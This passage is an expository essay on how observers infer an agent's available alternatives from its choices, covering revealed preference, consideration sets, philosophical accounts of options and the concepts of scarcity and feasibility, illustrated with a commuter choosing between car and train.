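# Inferring an agent's available alternatives from its observed behaviour

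## The problem of inferring what an agent could have chosen

Inferring an agent's available alternatives means working out, from what the agent did, which other actions or objects it could have chosen. Economists face this problem when they infer people's preferences from their purchases, philosophers when they ask what someone was free to do, and machine-learning researchers when they try to infer a system's aims or limits from a record of its behaviour. In each case, the observer sees the action the agent took but has to infer the alternatives and why the agent did not choose them.

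Consider a commuter who drives to work every day, fifty minutes each way, although a train would take thirty-five. An observer who knows only this much can explain it in at least four ways:

- No train runs when she needs one. The line is on the map, but the first departure leaves after her shift begins. A feature of the world, or of the agent's own abilities, that takes an alternative away is a *constraint*.
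- She has never heard of the train. This is *unawareness*: she has no conception of the alternative, which is different from knowing of it and thinking it a poor one.
- She knows of the train but did not think of it. If someone asked, she could describe the station, yet it does not cross her mind when she picks up her keys. This is *inattention*.
- She knows of the train, thinks about it and prefers to drive. Only here has she *rejected* it.

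An observer sees the same car on the same road whether or not the driver could have taken the train or thought of doing so. Her driving is evidence that she prefers the car to the train only if she weighed the two. If no train runs, or if she has never heard of it or did not think of it, she may be someone who would much rather spend thirty-five minutes reading on a train, and an observer who concluded that she likes driving would be wrong.

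A town council that wants fewer cars on the road needs to know why commuters don't take the train before it spends any money. An earlier departure would help commuters who can't use the current timetable, but those who have never heard of the line need something like a leaflet. Someone who knows the line but forgets it every morning probably needs a reminder when leaving the house. Someone who prefers driving will keep doing so unless the train becomes cheaper or more comfortable. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that firms have the same difficulty with a product nobody buys, since customers may dislike it or may never have noticed it, and the remedies differ.

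Blame is harder to assign. Suppose traffic makes her late to her child's nursery twice a week. Few people would blame her for not taking a train that does not run. If she has never heard of the line, her blame depends on whether she should have looked, and a newcomer to the town has a better excuse than someone who has lived there for ten years. Forgetting a train she knows about looks more like carelessness. If she thinks of the train each morning and drives anyway because she likes the radio, she has knowingly let other people wait.

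### Notation

Notation from Masatlioglu and colleagues helps distinguish these cases. A *menu*, S, is the set of alternatives that an observer knows or believes were available to the agent on one occasion. The agent picks c(S) from this menu. The *consideration set*, Γ(S), contains the members of S that the agent actually weighs. It is never empty, but it may be much smaller than S. The agent's preference ordering is ≻, where x ≻ y means that the agent prefers x to y. The ordering is complete (it ranks any two different alternatives) and transitive (if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z). Masatlioglu and colleagues study an agent who picks the highest-ranked member of Γ(S), which may not be the highest-ranked member of S.

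For the commuter, the observer writes S = {car, train} and records c(S) = car. If she considered the train and rejected it, then Γ(S) = {car, train} and car ≻ train. If she was unaware of the train or did not think of it, then Γ(S) = {car}, and the record does not show how she ranks the two. If no train runs, the observer wrote down the wrong menu, because the *feasible set*, the alternatives that her circumstances and abilities actually leave open, was {car}.

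Γ(S) shows that the commuter does not consider the train, but not why. A commuter who has never heard of the line and one who forgot it have the same consideration set, so telling them apart requires additional tools, such as formal models of unawareness. The list above also leaves out the commuter who knows the line and thinks of it, but wrongly believes that it closed last year. She does not weigh the train as something she could take, so it is missing from her Γ(S) too.

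### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

The standard method in economics for inferring what people want from what they choose is *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, his 1970 Nobel lecture, describes the problem it was meant to solve. Economists of the time held that people act to maximise their utility, or satisfaction. When asked what utility was, some answered, in effect, that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Without the redundant word, that claim reduces to what Samuelson called "people do what they do". He wanted to know what the theory ruled out in terms of observable prices and quantities.

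His answer was a test on two shopping trips. Let P¹ and Q¹ be the prices and the basket bought on the first trip, P² and Q² those on the second, and let P¹Q² be what the second basket would have cost at the first trip's prices. A shopper who maximises anything cannot produce both of these:

P¹Q² < P¹Q¹ and P²Q¹ < P²Q²

Suppose that apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves for 10. She could have bought two apples and four loaves for 8. The next week the prices swap, and she buys two apples and four loaves for 10, when last week's basket would have cost 8. Each week she chose one basket when she could have bought the other for less, so no single ranking of baskets can account for both purchases.

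The same idea carries over from baskets to menus. If the agent picks x from a menu that also contains y, the choice reveals a preference for x over y. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that no other choice reveal the opposite. In symbols:

If c(S) = x, and y is another member of S, then c(T) ≠ y for every menu T that contains x.

A commuter violates the axiom if she drives when the menu is {car, train} but takes the train when the menu is {car, train, bicycle}. Her first choice implies that she prefers the car to the train, and her second implies the reverse. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that under standard theory this pattern can only be explained as irrationality, because no single preference ordering produces both choices.

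If an observer knows what the agent chose from every possible menu, and the agent considers everything on each menu, the choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ordering produces them. A limited record of purchases can satisfy the axiom even when no such ordering produces it. Samuelson found the axiom adequate for two goods and conjectured that a version for longer chains of choices would be adequate for any number. In that version, an agent who chooses a first basket over a second, the second over a third, and so on, never chooses the last over the first. Samuelson could not prove the conjecture and left it out of the published theory. Hendrik Houthakker later formulated the chain version as the strong axiom and proved the conjecture.

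The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* describes an ordering obtained in this way as an "as if" preference. The agent behaves as if she ranked the options that way, but the ranking is not necessarily her true one. That may be all an economist needs to predict her next choice from a familiar menu, but the council or the nursery wants to know more than that about the commuter. The commuter's record also satisfies the weak axiom trivially, since it consists of one choice from one menu, repeated many times.

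### The assumption that the agent considers everything

Inferring car ≻ train from c(S) = car requires a premise that the axiom does not mention, Γ(S) = S, which means that the agent considers every feasible alternative. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and takes the best item there. Her favourite may be on the second page. If so, an observer who assumes that she saw everything will wrongly rank her favourite below the item she took, even though she followed her preference ordering among the items she saw.

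Dropping the premise and putting nothing in its place is no solution, because choices then carry no information about preferences at all. The proof takes two lines:

1. Take any choices c and any ordering ≻ whatever, and let Γ(S) = {c(S)} for every menu S.
2. Then c(S) is the highest-ranked member of Γ(S), being its only member, so ≻ and Γ together yield exactly the choices c.

The commuter's record therefore fits a strong preference for trains as well as it fits a strong preference for cars. Statisticians and economists would say that her choices do not *identify* her preference, because more than one preference fits the data and the stated assumptions. An observer who is unsure of the menu has the same problem, since he can suppose that the chosen action was always the only feasible one, and every preference ordering then fits.

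A long and consistent record of choices does not help either. If an agent's choices always satisfy the weak axiom, she may be considering everything and following one ordering, or she may be noticing only the item she picks. Masatlioglu and colleagues concede that choice data cannot separate the two. This is true even in their own model, which assumes that removing an item the agent was ignoring leaves her consideration set unchanged (they call this an attention filter). They infer preferences and attention from certain shifts in choice between menus, so they can infer nothing about what a perfectly consistent chooser prefers or what she overlooked.

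The inference needs an assumption about attention, and sometimes a modest one is enough. Suppose that the agent always considers at least two alternatives. She must then consider both options on any menu of two, so every choice from a pair reveals a preference, and the choices from all the pairs give the whole ordering. Masatlioglu and colleagues call this result trivial, and mathematically it is. Applied to the commuter, though, it would imply that she rejected the alternative, when nobody has checked whether she considers two alternatives each morning.

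Masatlioglu and colleagues cite a 2008 chapter by the philosopher Daniel Hausman for two points: a person may choose y over a preferred x because she does not realise that x is available, and without assumptions about which options she considered, any preference can fit any behaviour. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman called for economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference, arguing that its defenders had mistaken the fair demand that economics be testable for a demand that it never mention subjective states. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, lists the "argument from belief" as one of the two objections that philosophers of economics most often raise against the theory.

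A defender can reply that the observer should define the menu as the agent sees it. The commuter who has never heard of the train then chooses from {car}, and the observer concludes nothing false about her from that choice. This avoids the false inference, but the observer can no longer read the menu off a timetable and has to infer it, which is the original problem.

Another response is to deny that preferences are anything over and above behaviour. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs merely redescribe people's dispositions to behave, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena. The practical question of what the commuter really wants remains on either view. Even for a behaviourist, the answer depends on her dispositions, which include what she would do if someone handed her a leaflet,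 or if the first train left an hour earlier. Her record of driving doesn't show this, just as it doesn't show her state of mind.

Economists knew of the difficulty well before Hausman. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, points to a passage in Block and Marschak's 1960 study of people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. Their data were the probabilities that a person picks each alternative from each possible set. If a man sometimes takes *a* and sometimes *b*, they wrote, he may have trouble perceiving the relevant characteristics of the two objects, or he may perceive them perfectly well and like both about equally. They called these causes "perceptibility" and "desirability", and thought the difference important for predicting what people will do when one changes and the other does not.

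Problems of perceptibility in this sense include misjudging an alternative as well as overlooking it. The commuter might consider the train every morning but reject it because she wrongly believes it takes an hour, a mistake that a glance at the timetable would correct. Caplin concludes that final choices are inadequate evidence once information is incomplete, and that researchers must also collect other data, such as what people believe, how long they take to decide and how they search.

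This suggests an order of work for the observer of the commuter. He first decides what counts as an alternative, including whether "the train" means any train or the 7.12 in particular, and whether it is open to a woman who could catch it but believes that she cannot. He then identifies the kind of ignorance he suspects, since never having heard of the line and having forgotten it leave different evidence. Next he looks for patterns in behaviour already on record, such as what she does when the car is at the garage, what her neighbours do, and which turnings she takes on the way. He intervenes last, partly because intervening costs more and partly because it changes what he is trying to measure. Once he has handed her the leaflet, she has heard of the train, so he cannot repeat that test on her.

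## Whose options count: what the agent can do and what it believes it can do

Suppose the commuter could catch the 7.12 but believes it stopped running last year. A railway planner would count the train among her alternatives because it has a seat for her. Someone trying to predict how she will travel tomorrow would leave it out. Philosophers call an alternative an *option* when it counts as open to the agent for judging her decision, and they disagree about whether her options depend on the facts or on her beliefs. Before looking at her behaviour, the observer has to decide whether he wants to infer what she could do or what she believed she could do, because evidence about the first may be little help in inferring the second.

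### Options as what the agent can make true

Decision theorists usually define options by ability. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, quotes two influential definitions. Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1965 that an act is a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". A proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as "she takes the train this morning", and on Jeffrey's account she chooses it by making it true. David Lewis's definition of 1981 is stricter. He looks for a list of propositions about what the agent does that meets three conditions:

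- The propositions form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true whatever happens.
- The agent can make any one of them true at will.
- She cannot make true at will anything more detailed, meaning a proposition that implies one on the list without following from it.

The last condition determines how finely to divide what she can do. If she can choose between the front and rear carriages, "she takes the train" is too coarse, and the list needs a separate entry for each carriage.

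In the blog post *What are our options?*, Schwarz argues that this condition makes the definition fail. Let H be the proposition that he raises his hand, and R the proposition that Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. He can make "H and R" true by raising his hand, and false by keeping it down. Since "H and R" is more detailed than H, H is not an option. The same goes for anything else he might do, so every option must imply R. But then the options do not form a partition, because none of them is true if Caesar did not cross. Hedden reads Lewis as counting too many things as options. Schwarz replies in a later post, *What are our options? (again)*, that in many situations Lewis's wording counts nothing as an option.

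Building a fact into an option does no harm if the agent is certain of it. If she is unsure, it distorts the standard formula for ranking options, which gives each proposition A an expected utility:

EU(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Oᵢ | A) × U(Oᵢ)

The Oᵢ are the possible outcomes, U(Oᵢ) is how much the agent values each one, and Cr(Oᵢ | A) is how probable she thinks each one is, supposing that A is true. Schwarz imagines a quiz show in which raising a hand (H) is a bet that Caesar crossed the Rubicon (R). If "H and R" is the option, the probability of winning given that option is 1, so the bet comes out best however much the contestant doubts that Caesar crossed.

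Schwarz's first repair was to require that no option imply a fact that the agent neither controls nor is certain of. He later withdrew the exact wording but kept the principle that an option should contain nothing about the world that the agent is unsure of. This principle affects whether an observer should list "the train" or "the 7.12" among a commuter's options. "She catches the 7.12" assumes that the 7.12 runs. If she doubts that it will, "she is on the platform by 7.10" is the safer description.

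A description can also leave out too much. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that it has to distinguish the act from every other act the agent could choose. He illustrates the difficulty with Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman in effect chooses between thousands of joint settings, yet he could not describe any of them. Schwarz thinks coarser descriptions usually work well enough in practice, because the missing details rarely change which option is best. An observer can probably ignore which foot the commuter puts on the platform first, but not which train she takes if one would make her late for work.

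### Hedden's hiker at the creek

Hedden asks which propositions the formula should rank. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but nobody ought to bring it about now, because nobody can. He wants a list that suits the *subjective ought*, the sense of "ought" that depends on how the agent believes the world to be. If a friend has a headache and you have good reason to think that your pills are painkillers, you subjectively ought to hand them over, even if they are in fact rat poison. Hedden expects this "ought" to guide the agent, to support praise and criticism of her, and to predict what she will do if she is rational. He argues that it can do so only if options meet three requirements:

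- *Ability*: if something is an option for an agent, she is able to do it.
- *Belief*: if something is an option for an agent, she believes that she is able to do it.
- *Dependence on the mind*: if something is an option for an agent, it is an option for any agent with the same beliefs and desires. (Philosophers say that options "supervene" on beliefs and desires.)

Hedden's main example is a hiker, Jane, who comes to a creek. She can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording it would be best, and she is strong enough to do it, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts she would get across. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not fording it.

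Jane's risk of drowning enters the expected-utility calculation only if her option is deciding to ford the creek, rather than fording it. Suppose she values getting across at 10, taking the detour at 6, going home at 0 and drowning at −50, and believes she has a 70 per cent chance of getting across if she tries. "Jane fords the creek" means that she reaches the other side, so the probability of drowning given that proposition is zero, and its expected utility of 10 beats the detour. "Jane decides to ford the creek" allows for failure, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, and the detour is better.

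Hedden then imagines a double of Jane who has the same beliefs and desires but is too weak to ford the creek in front of her. If options are whatever an agent is able to do, then Jane ought to wade in and her double ought to go home, although neither can tell which of the two she is. He tries three definitions of an option based on ability, finds that each fails at least one requirement, and proposes a fourth.

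| What counts as an option | Ability | Belief | Dependence on the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent is able to do | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Whatever she believes she is able to do | Not met | Met | Met |
| Whatever she knows she is able to do | Met | Met | Not met |
| Whatever decisions she is able to make | Met | Met | Met, according to Hedden |

Knowledge fails the last requirement. If Jane and her double both feel confident that they can ford the creek, Jane knows that she can, while her double has the same belief and is wrong. If options depended on knowledge, fording would therefore be an option for Jane but not for her double.

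Under the fourth definition, an agent's options at a given moment are the propositions of the form "she decides now to do such-and-such" that she is able to make true. Hedden defends this definition by examining what it takes to be able to decide something. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that you can decide to do a thing if and only if you do not believe that the decision would fail. If so, the decisions Jane can make depend only on her beliefs, and her double can make the same ones. Hedden argues that rival accounts lead to the same result, as long as they make the ability to decide depend only on the agent's mind.

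The definition of an option also affects what an observer infers from behaviour. Hedden discusses a professor who is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing would be best, but she believes that if she accepts she will put it off and never write, which would be worst. If "accept and write" is an option because she is able to do both, it seems that she ought to accept, and also that she ought to decline. On Hedden's view, all she can decide now is whether to accept, and given what she expects of herself, she ought to decline. An observer who counted "accept and write" among her options would wrongly conclude that she did not want to write the article, when in fact she declined because she expected never to write it.

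### Koon's objection

The weak point in Hedden's view is the claim that the ability to decide depends only on the agent's mind. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an agent with a hidden intervener who will stop him if he is about to make a choice the intervener doesn't want. The agent, for his own reasons, makes the choice the intervener wants, so the intervener never acts. Such cases are a problem for Hedden because the intervener seems to make a decision unavailable to the agent without changing anything in his mind.

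Hedden recognised this difficulty and replied that someone watched by such an intervener cannot properly exercise his capacity for reason, so the demands of rationality do not apply to him. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, answers with a man who has some savings and three apparent options: investing the money, spending it on lottery tickets, or jumping into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will rewire his brain if he is about to choose the woodchipper, but she will not interfere with his financial choices. He buys the tickets. It seems fair to criticise him for not investing, even though he had an intervener.

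Hedden later limited his reply to cases where an intervener blocks the option that looks best to the agent. Koon then replaced the angel with an imp who will block only the investment. It would surely be irrational for the man to jump into the woodchipper instead of buying the tickets, so rationality still makes some demands on him.

Koon also has a more general argument, which needs no intervener. It concerns mental duplicates, meaning agents whose total internal mental state is the same:

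1. Any agent, at any time, could have a mental duplicate who ceases to exist immediately afterwards.
2. That duplicate cannot carry out any of the options she seems to have, because even making a decision takes time.
3. By the ability requirement, an agent who cannot carry out any of her apparent options has no options.
4. So any agent, at any time, could have a mental duplicate with no options.
5. By the requirement that options depend only on the mind, an agent has no options if she could have a mental duplicate with none.
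6. So no agent ever has any options.

An unseen bus is enough to make the first premise true, and Koon holds that the second is true of everyone except godlike beings. The conclusion is absurd, so we must reject either the requirement that agents be able to take their options or the claim that options depend only on the mind. Koon keeps the ability requirement, because without it people could be criticized for failing to cure cancer. He concludes that options depend partly on the outside world. He proposes building them from the smallest movements that an agent consciously controls, and admits that this produces a very large number of options.

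A defender of Hedden has at least two answers. The first is to restrict the requirement to agents who have full control over their decisions. Jane and her double must then have the same options only if nothing is about to stop either of them from deciding, so the requirement doesn't cover a duplicate in front of a bus. This blocks step 5. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory in much the same way, but he notes that the theory might then also have to leave out people who merely suspect that something will stop them. Another problem is that an agent can't tell from her own mind whether the theory applies to her.

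The defender could instead reject step 3 by using "able" in the sense in which, as Schwarz observes, a pianist can play even when there is no piano around. In that sense, a woman about to be hit by a bus is still able to decide things and only lacks the time. But this reply keeps the wording of Hedden's ability requirement while defeating most of its purpose, since he wanted it to ensure that nobody ought to do what she cannot do, and a pianist with no piano cannot play anything now.

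Koon's argument seems to succeed against the requirement as Hedden first stated it, but the restricted version survives. Even so, an observer with a complete account of the commuter's beliefs and desires would have to look at the world to find out what she could have done, or even what she could have decided.

### When the agent is wrong about her options

Koon argues that the subjective ought could guide, evaluate and predict perfectly only if options were transparent, meaning that an agent's options and her beliefs about them always match. But an agent may have an option that she doesn't know about, or believe in one that she doesn't have. Schwarz describes an agent who makes both mistakes. She believes that her options are A and B, when in fact they are A and C, and B and C would each be better than A. It would be wrong to predict that she will do C, since she is not aware of it, or B,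 since it is not in her power.

Suppose a commuter would rather take the 7.12 train or the new express bus than drive, but the railway cancelled the train last night and she has never heard of the bus. She walks to the station, finds no train, goes home and drives. An observer who knows the real timetable but records only how she got to work will list her options as the car and the bus, and conclude that she prefers driving to the bus. If he had watched her walk to the station, he would have had reason to doubt this, because the walk shows that she expected a train and preferred it to driving.

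Schwarz's own proposal helps to explain why the failed attempt is informative. He describes a robot whose decision system sends a command that normally moves it left, though a slippery floor or a glass wall may stop it. If the robot puts the chance of interference at 20 per cent, "move left" is not a suitable option for it. Schwarz treats the option as a bare label in the robot's probability model that stands for the command. Given that label, the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving left, and it can revise that figure as it learns. The robot's beliefs and goals explain which command it sends, while the floor helps to explain where it ends up. A robot that has not moved may have sent no command, or it may have tried to go left and slipped. Schwarz suggests modelling human choices in the same way, with internal control states in place of motor commands.

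### Options as mental representations

*Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, defines an option as a mental representation of a course of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible for herself. Someone choosing where to take a partner for dinner does not choose from every restaurant in town, because she may not know them all. That example is also compatible with the view that options exist in the world and the mind filters them. The abstract argues against this view with the example of a painter deciding what to paint, who is imagining something new and has no existing set of pictures to choose from.

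On this account, an alternative can be missing from an agent's options because she lacks the information to imagine it, or because she has imagined it and judged it infeasible for her. The abstract applies this to social disadvantage. One young person may know so little about medicine that becoming a doctor never occurs to him. Another can picture the career in detail but doesn't believe that people like her become doctors. Neither applies to medical school, so their application records look the same. A school could help the first student by giving him information, but the second probably has it already and needs a reason to think she could succeed.

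The commuter who thinks the train stopped running is like the second student, and the one who has never heard of the line is like the first. Formal models of unawareness are designed for the latter case. The abstract also predicts that if an agent can imagine a course of action but it is not among her options, she must have judged it infeasible. This seems too strong, because the forgetful commuter can imagine taking the train and would agree that she could catch it, but she does not think of it in the morning. An observer who relied on the prediction would mistake her forgetfulness for a lack of confidence.

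The account also fails Hedden's ability requirement, because an agent may believe something is feasible when it isn't. This is a serious fault in a theory of what she ought to do, but much less serious in a description of how she came to choose, since people do deliberate about things they cannot do.

*Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options* describes a person whose partner has severe and worsening mental illness, and who sees the choice as saving the partner or watching them drown. The friend who tells the story thinks saving them is no longer possible, and that the real choice is between letting the partner drown and drowning too. In other cases in the essay, the action is available, so the observer's menu is correct, but the agent is wrong about what will follow. For example, lawmakers who cap prices after a flood may expect shops to sell the same goods for less, but according to the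 essay, usually nobody sells them at all.

When an agent believes it has an option that does not exist, an observer can infer the reverse of its preferences. Suppose a man prefers a job in his home town to one he has been offered in the city, and prefers either job to unemployment. He turns down the city job because he is sure the local one will come up, but it never existed, and he ends up unemployed. An observer who knows that the real alternatives were the city job and unemployment will conclude that he prefers unemployment. The notation of Masatlioglu and colleagues cannot represent his mistake, because their consideration set Γ(S) contains only members of the menu S, and the local job was never on the menu. The observer needs a separate list of the options the man believed he had.

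### A working rule

Which notion of an option to use depends on what the observer wants to know.

To predict what an agent will attempt, an observer should list the alternatives that the agent believes are open and is likely to think of, whether or not they exist. The observer then needs the facts to predict what the attempt will lead to. For example, if a commuter doesn't know that her train has been cancelled, the observer can use her beliefs to predict that she will walk to the station, and the cancellation to predict that she will then drive.

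To explain a choice, an observer needs to know which options the agent believed it had when it chose, and why those beliefs left out any options it really had. The agent can only have rejected options it believed it had. If one of those options did not exist, the observer should treat the agent's attempt to get it as evidence of what the agent wanted, and be cautious about inferring preferences from what the agent ended up with.

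*Advice* should start from what is actually feasible, including alternatives the agent has never heard of, since telling her about them is often the most useful thing an adviser can do. Some philosophers define feasibility by how likely she is to succeed if she tries, and an adviser should in any case mention the risk of failure. Telling Jane to "ford the creek" is poor advice if she may not get across. It is better to tell her how strong the current is and where other hikers have crossed.

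Judging blame requires both the facts and the agent's point of view. It is unfair to blame someone for not doing what she could not do, and usually unfair to blame her for missing an alternative she had no reason to suspect. For cases in which her ignorance is her own fault, Koon suggests that something is an option only if she ought to believe, given her evidence, that she can do it. He would keep Hedden's belief requirement for a separate sense of "ought" that depends on what she actually believes. Koon's test explains why the newcomer to the town has a better excuse than the long-time resident, who has walked past the station every week.

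That test does not settle how to treat forgetting. The philosopher Douglas Portmore discusses options in the paper *What Are Our Options?* and the 2019 book *Opting for the Best*. According to Kahn's review, the book ties options to a kind of control that an agent has when she can recognise her reasons and respond to them. Someone who forgets a deadline had that control and failed to use it well, so she is responsible even though she never meant to miss it. By the same reasoning, the commuter who forgets the train is responsible for being late to the nursery. Kahn worries that the account is circular, because whether she used her capacities well depends on whether using them well was an option for her. An observer can avoid some of that difficulty by checking whether the commuter remembers the train on other mornings, or when something reminds her of it.

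## Scarcity and feasibility: when circumstances rule an alternative out

An observer can check a timetable to see whether a commuter could have caught a 6 a.m. train, but most constraints are harder to establish. Someone may be able to afford either of two things but not both, or may be able to do something only with a great deal of luck or by making a sacrifice that almost nobody would make. Economists study such limits as scarcity, and political philosophers study them as feasibility. An observer needs to understand both, because an agent cannot have rejected an alternative that circumstances had already ruled out.

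### Scarce means with alternative uses

The standard account of scarcity comes from the British economist Lionel Robbins, who in 1932 defined economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, explains that Robbins was rejecting an older definition of economics as the study of the causes of material welfare. For Robbins, neither the ends nor the means have to be material. Someone who spends an hour praying can't spend it earning money, and the earnings they give up are part of the *opportunity cost* of praying.

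Suppose a student has £100 to last the month. She would like a winter coat, which costs £70, and a place on an evening course, which costs £60. Let x be 1 if she buys the coat and 0 if she doesn't, and let y be the same for the course. She can afford any combination for which

70x + 60y ≤ 100

That leaves three packages: neither, the coat alone, and the course alone. Both together would cost £130.

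A student who can afford a coat or a course, but not both, enrols on the course and goes without the coat. An observer who checks the items one at a time will find that she could have bought the coat, and may conclude that she doesn't much want one. But she could have bought it only by giving up the course. If she weighed all three packages (the coat alone, the course alone, and neither), her choice shows that she prefers the course alone to the coat alone. It doesn't show whether she would have liked the coat as well, since a student who would refuse the coat as a gift might have made the same choice. The observer should therefore list her alternatives as whole packages.

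The same mistake is possible with resources other than money. Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, imagines a reform that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A government might be able to meet each requirement separately but not all of them together, because building up one resource uses up another.

### Is scarcity a fact about the world?

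Robbins and most economists after him thought of scarcity as part of the human condition, because wants are endless and means are limited. The student's case suggests separating wants from means. Her £100 and the two prices determine which packages she can buy, but whether £100 is too little depends on what she wants. If she wanted only the course, she could still buy the same three packages, but she would never notice the limit.

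Claassen attributes scarcity mostly to people's ends. He describes anthropological work on hunter-gatherers who consumed little, worked short hours and wanted little more, so they seldom experienced scarcity except when something like a drought cut off their supplies. Scarcity is permanent only if wants keep growing ahead of production. Some writers attribute this growth to advertising, and others to competition for status, in which people want certain goods because others can't have them. Claassen concludes that scarcity is universal within a framework of private property and markets, but that the framework is a social construct. On this view, an observer should not assume that people who own little wanted more and could not get it.

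In *A comment on scarcity*, Buechner (2014) complains that Robbins never defined the word. Textbooks commonly argue that a good is scarce if, at a price of zero, people would want more of it than there is. Buechner replies that if everything were free, nobody would produce anything. He defines scarcity as a shortage of means for some end that is difficult or impossible to fix, such as soldiers running out of bullets in battle or a weekend sailor having no wind. Scarcity in this sense depends on the agent's ends, which determine whether her means are sufficient, and on the world, which determines whether she can get more.

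Buechner also argues that goods for sale at a price are not scarce in a normally functioning economy. Nobody complains of a scarcity of salt, because anyone who runs out can buy some. This may be true of the market as a whole, but it doesn't help much in judging one person's choice. He says that people who are unwilling or unable to pay the price cannot be said to demand the good. That groups a student who can't afford a coat with one who doesn't want one, when these are the two people an observer most needs to tell apart.

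*Scarcity concept in the contemporary mainstream economic science* (Durán-Sandoval, Durán-Romero and Uleri, 2023) argues that economists have changed their minds about what kind of claim scarcity is. For Adam Smith and David Ricardo, it was an observable condition of a particular market, and usually temporary, because a shortage raised the price and attracted producers until supply caught up. Ricardo made an exception for goods such as old coins and rare wines, whose supply labour cannot increase. Thomas Malthus thought scarcity unavoidable, but he based this on claims about population and food that evidence could contradict. The marginalists of the 1870s instead derived scarcity from the assumption that people have innumerable wants. An observer who starts from that assumption will find scarcity behind every choice, so finding it provides no information about the particular agent.

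Sturn (2016), in *Scarce Means, Competing Ends*, follows David Hume in treating scarcity as a feature of the environment that may or may not be present, rather than as the starting point of all economic analysis. This view comes closest to making scarcity a fact about the world. Sturn also discusses Robbins's claim that a society of pleasure-seekers and a society of ascetics face the same kind of allocation problem, with different relative prices. He agrees that ascetics also have to allocate things, but doubts that modelling their values as if they were a demand for consumer goods is always illuminating.

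Suppose an ascetic has very little money and lives on bread. His poverty removes meat from his feasible set, but it doesn't explain his diet if he would eat bread anyway. An observer can establish from prices and incomes that a limit exists. To show that the limit explains what someone did, the observer also needs evidence of what that person would have done without it.

### Four accounts of feasibility

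A budget clearly separates what someone can buy from what they can't, but other limits are less clear. If the commuter leaves home late and has to sprint for the 7.12, it isn't obvious whether catching it is feasible.

An agent may be able to do something that it will almost certainly never do. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, gives a well-known example from the philosopher David Estlund, which she adapts to herself. Suppose nothing anyone could offer would induce her to dance like a chicken in front of her students. The probability that she will do it is close to zero, yet she obviously could. Feasibility therefore can't be defined as a high enough probability that the agent will act, and an observer who concludes that an agent can't do something because it never does makes the same mistake as that definition.

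**Success if the agent tries.** Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible for an agent if and only if she would be reasonably likely to succeed in bringing it about if she tried. The dance easily meets this condition, but successful open-heart surgery by a layman does not, even though he might get it right by an extraordinary fluke. The definition leaves open what "reasonably likely" means. Stemplowska assumes a threshold of at least 50 per cent for the sake of argument and says she would accept a higher or lower one.

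**Hard and soft constraints.** Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith use two tests. Their binary test rules out an action that conflicts with any *hard constraint*, one that nobody could overcome. Their scalar test then ranks what is left by how probable success is if the agent tries, given *soft constraints* such as institutions and culture, which can change. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts the two ideas into symbols, where O is an outcome and A an action that some agent has available:

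BF(O) if and only if there is an A for which P(O | A) > 0

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

For Lawford-Smith, an outcome has binary feasibility if at least one available action gives it a probability above zero. Its scalar feasibility is its probability given the best available action. In her example, the grapes in a vineyard will soon go bad. If a fruit-pickers' union is free to help, the outcome in which someone picks them all is highly feasible. If only one worker is nearby, its probability is zero or close to it. Lawford-Smith keeps the binary test weak because a strict one might rule out very good outcomes too early. She expects feasibility judgements to rely mostly on the scalar measure.

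The phrase "best available action" needs care when the agent doesn't know which action is best. *The Concept of Feasibility* points out that if trying meant performing the objectively best series of movements, brain surgery would be feasible for someone with no medical training, since some series of movements would succeed. It suggests that trying should mean doing what the agent believes will work. Similarly, a burglar can physically turn a dial to the right numbers, but opening the safe is hardly feasible for him if he doesn't know them.

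**Attainable resources.** Wiens begins with the economist's production possibility frontier, the boundary of what an economy can produce from its inputs, and extends it to resources of every kind, including institutions, technology and people's motivation. On his account, an outcome is feasible only if the agents could get from their present resources to a stock that would let them produce it. He objects to Lawford-Smith's weak binary test partly because it doesn't match how people use the word "feasible". When Nigeria's president Goodluck Jonathan said that 2017 was "not feasible" as a start date for African free trade, he did not mean it would break the laws of nature.

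Wiens's test gives only a necessary condition for feasibility, so it can rule things out but cannot establish that anything is feasible. Southwood notes in *The feasibility issue* that the test doesn't rule out winning ten lotteries in a day. Wiens also doubts that anyone can estimate the feasibility frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. His doubt applies to an observer's claim that a government "had no choice", because that claim depends on resources that nobody tried to obtain.

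**Worth deliberating about.** In later work, Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, starts from what people use the idea for. He argues that to call an action feasible is to treat it as a fitting thing for the agent to deliberate about. Deliberation aims at settling what one will do by deciding, so an action fails if some insurmountable obstacle prevents the agent from

- performing it at all,
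- deciding to perform it, or
- making her success depend on the decision in the right way.

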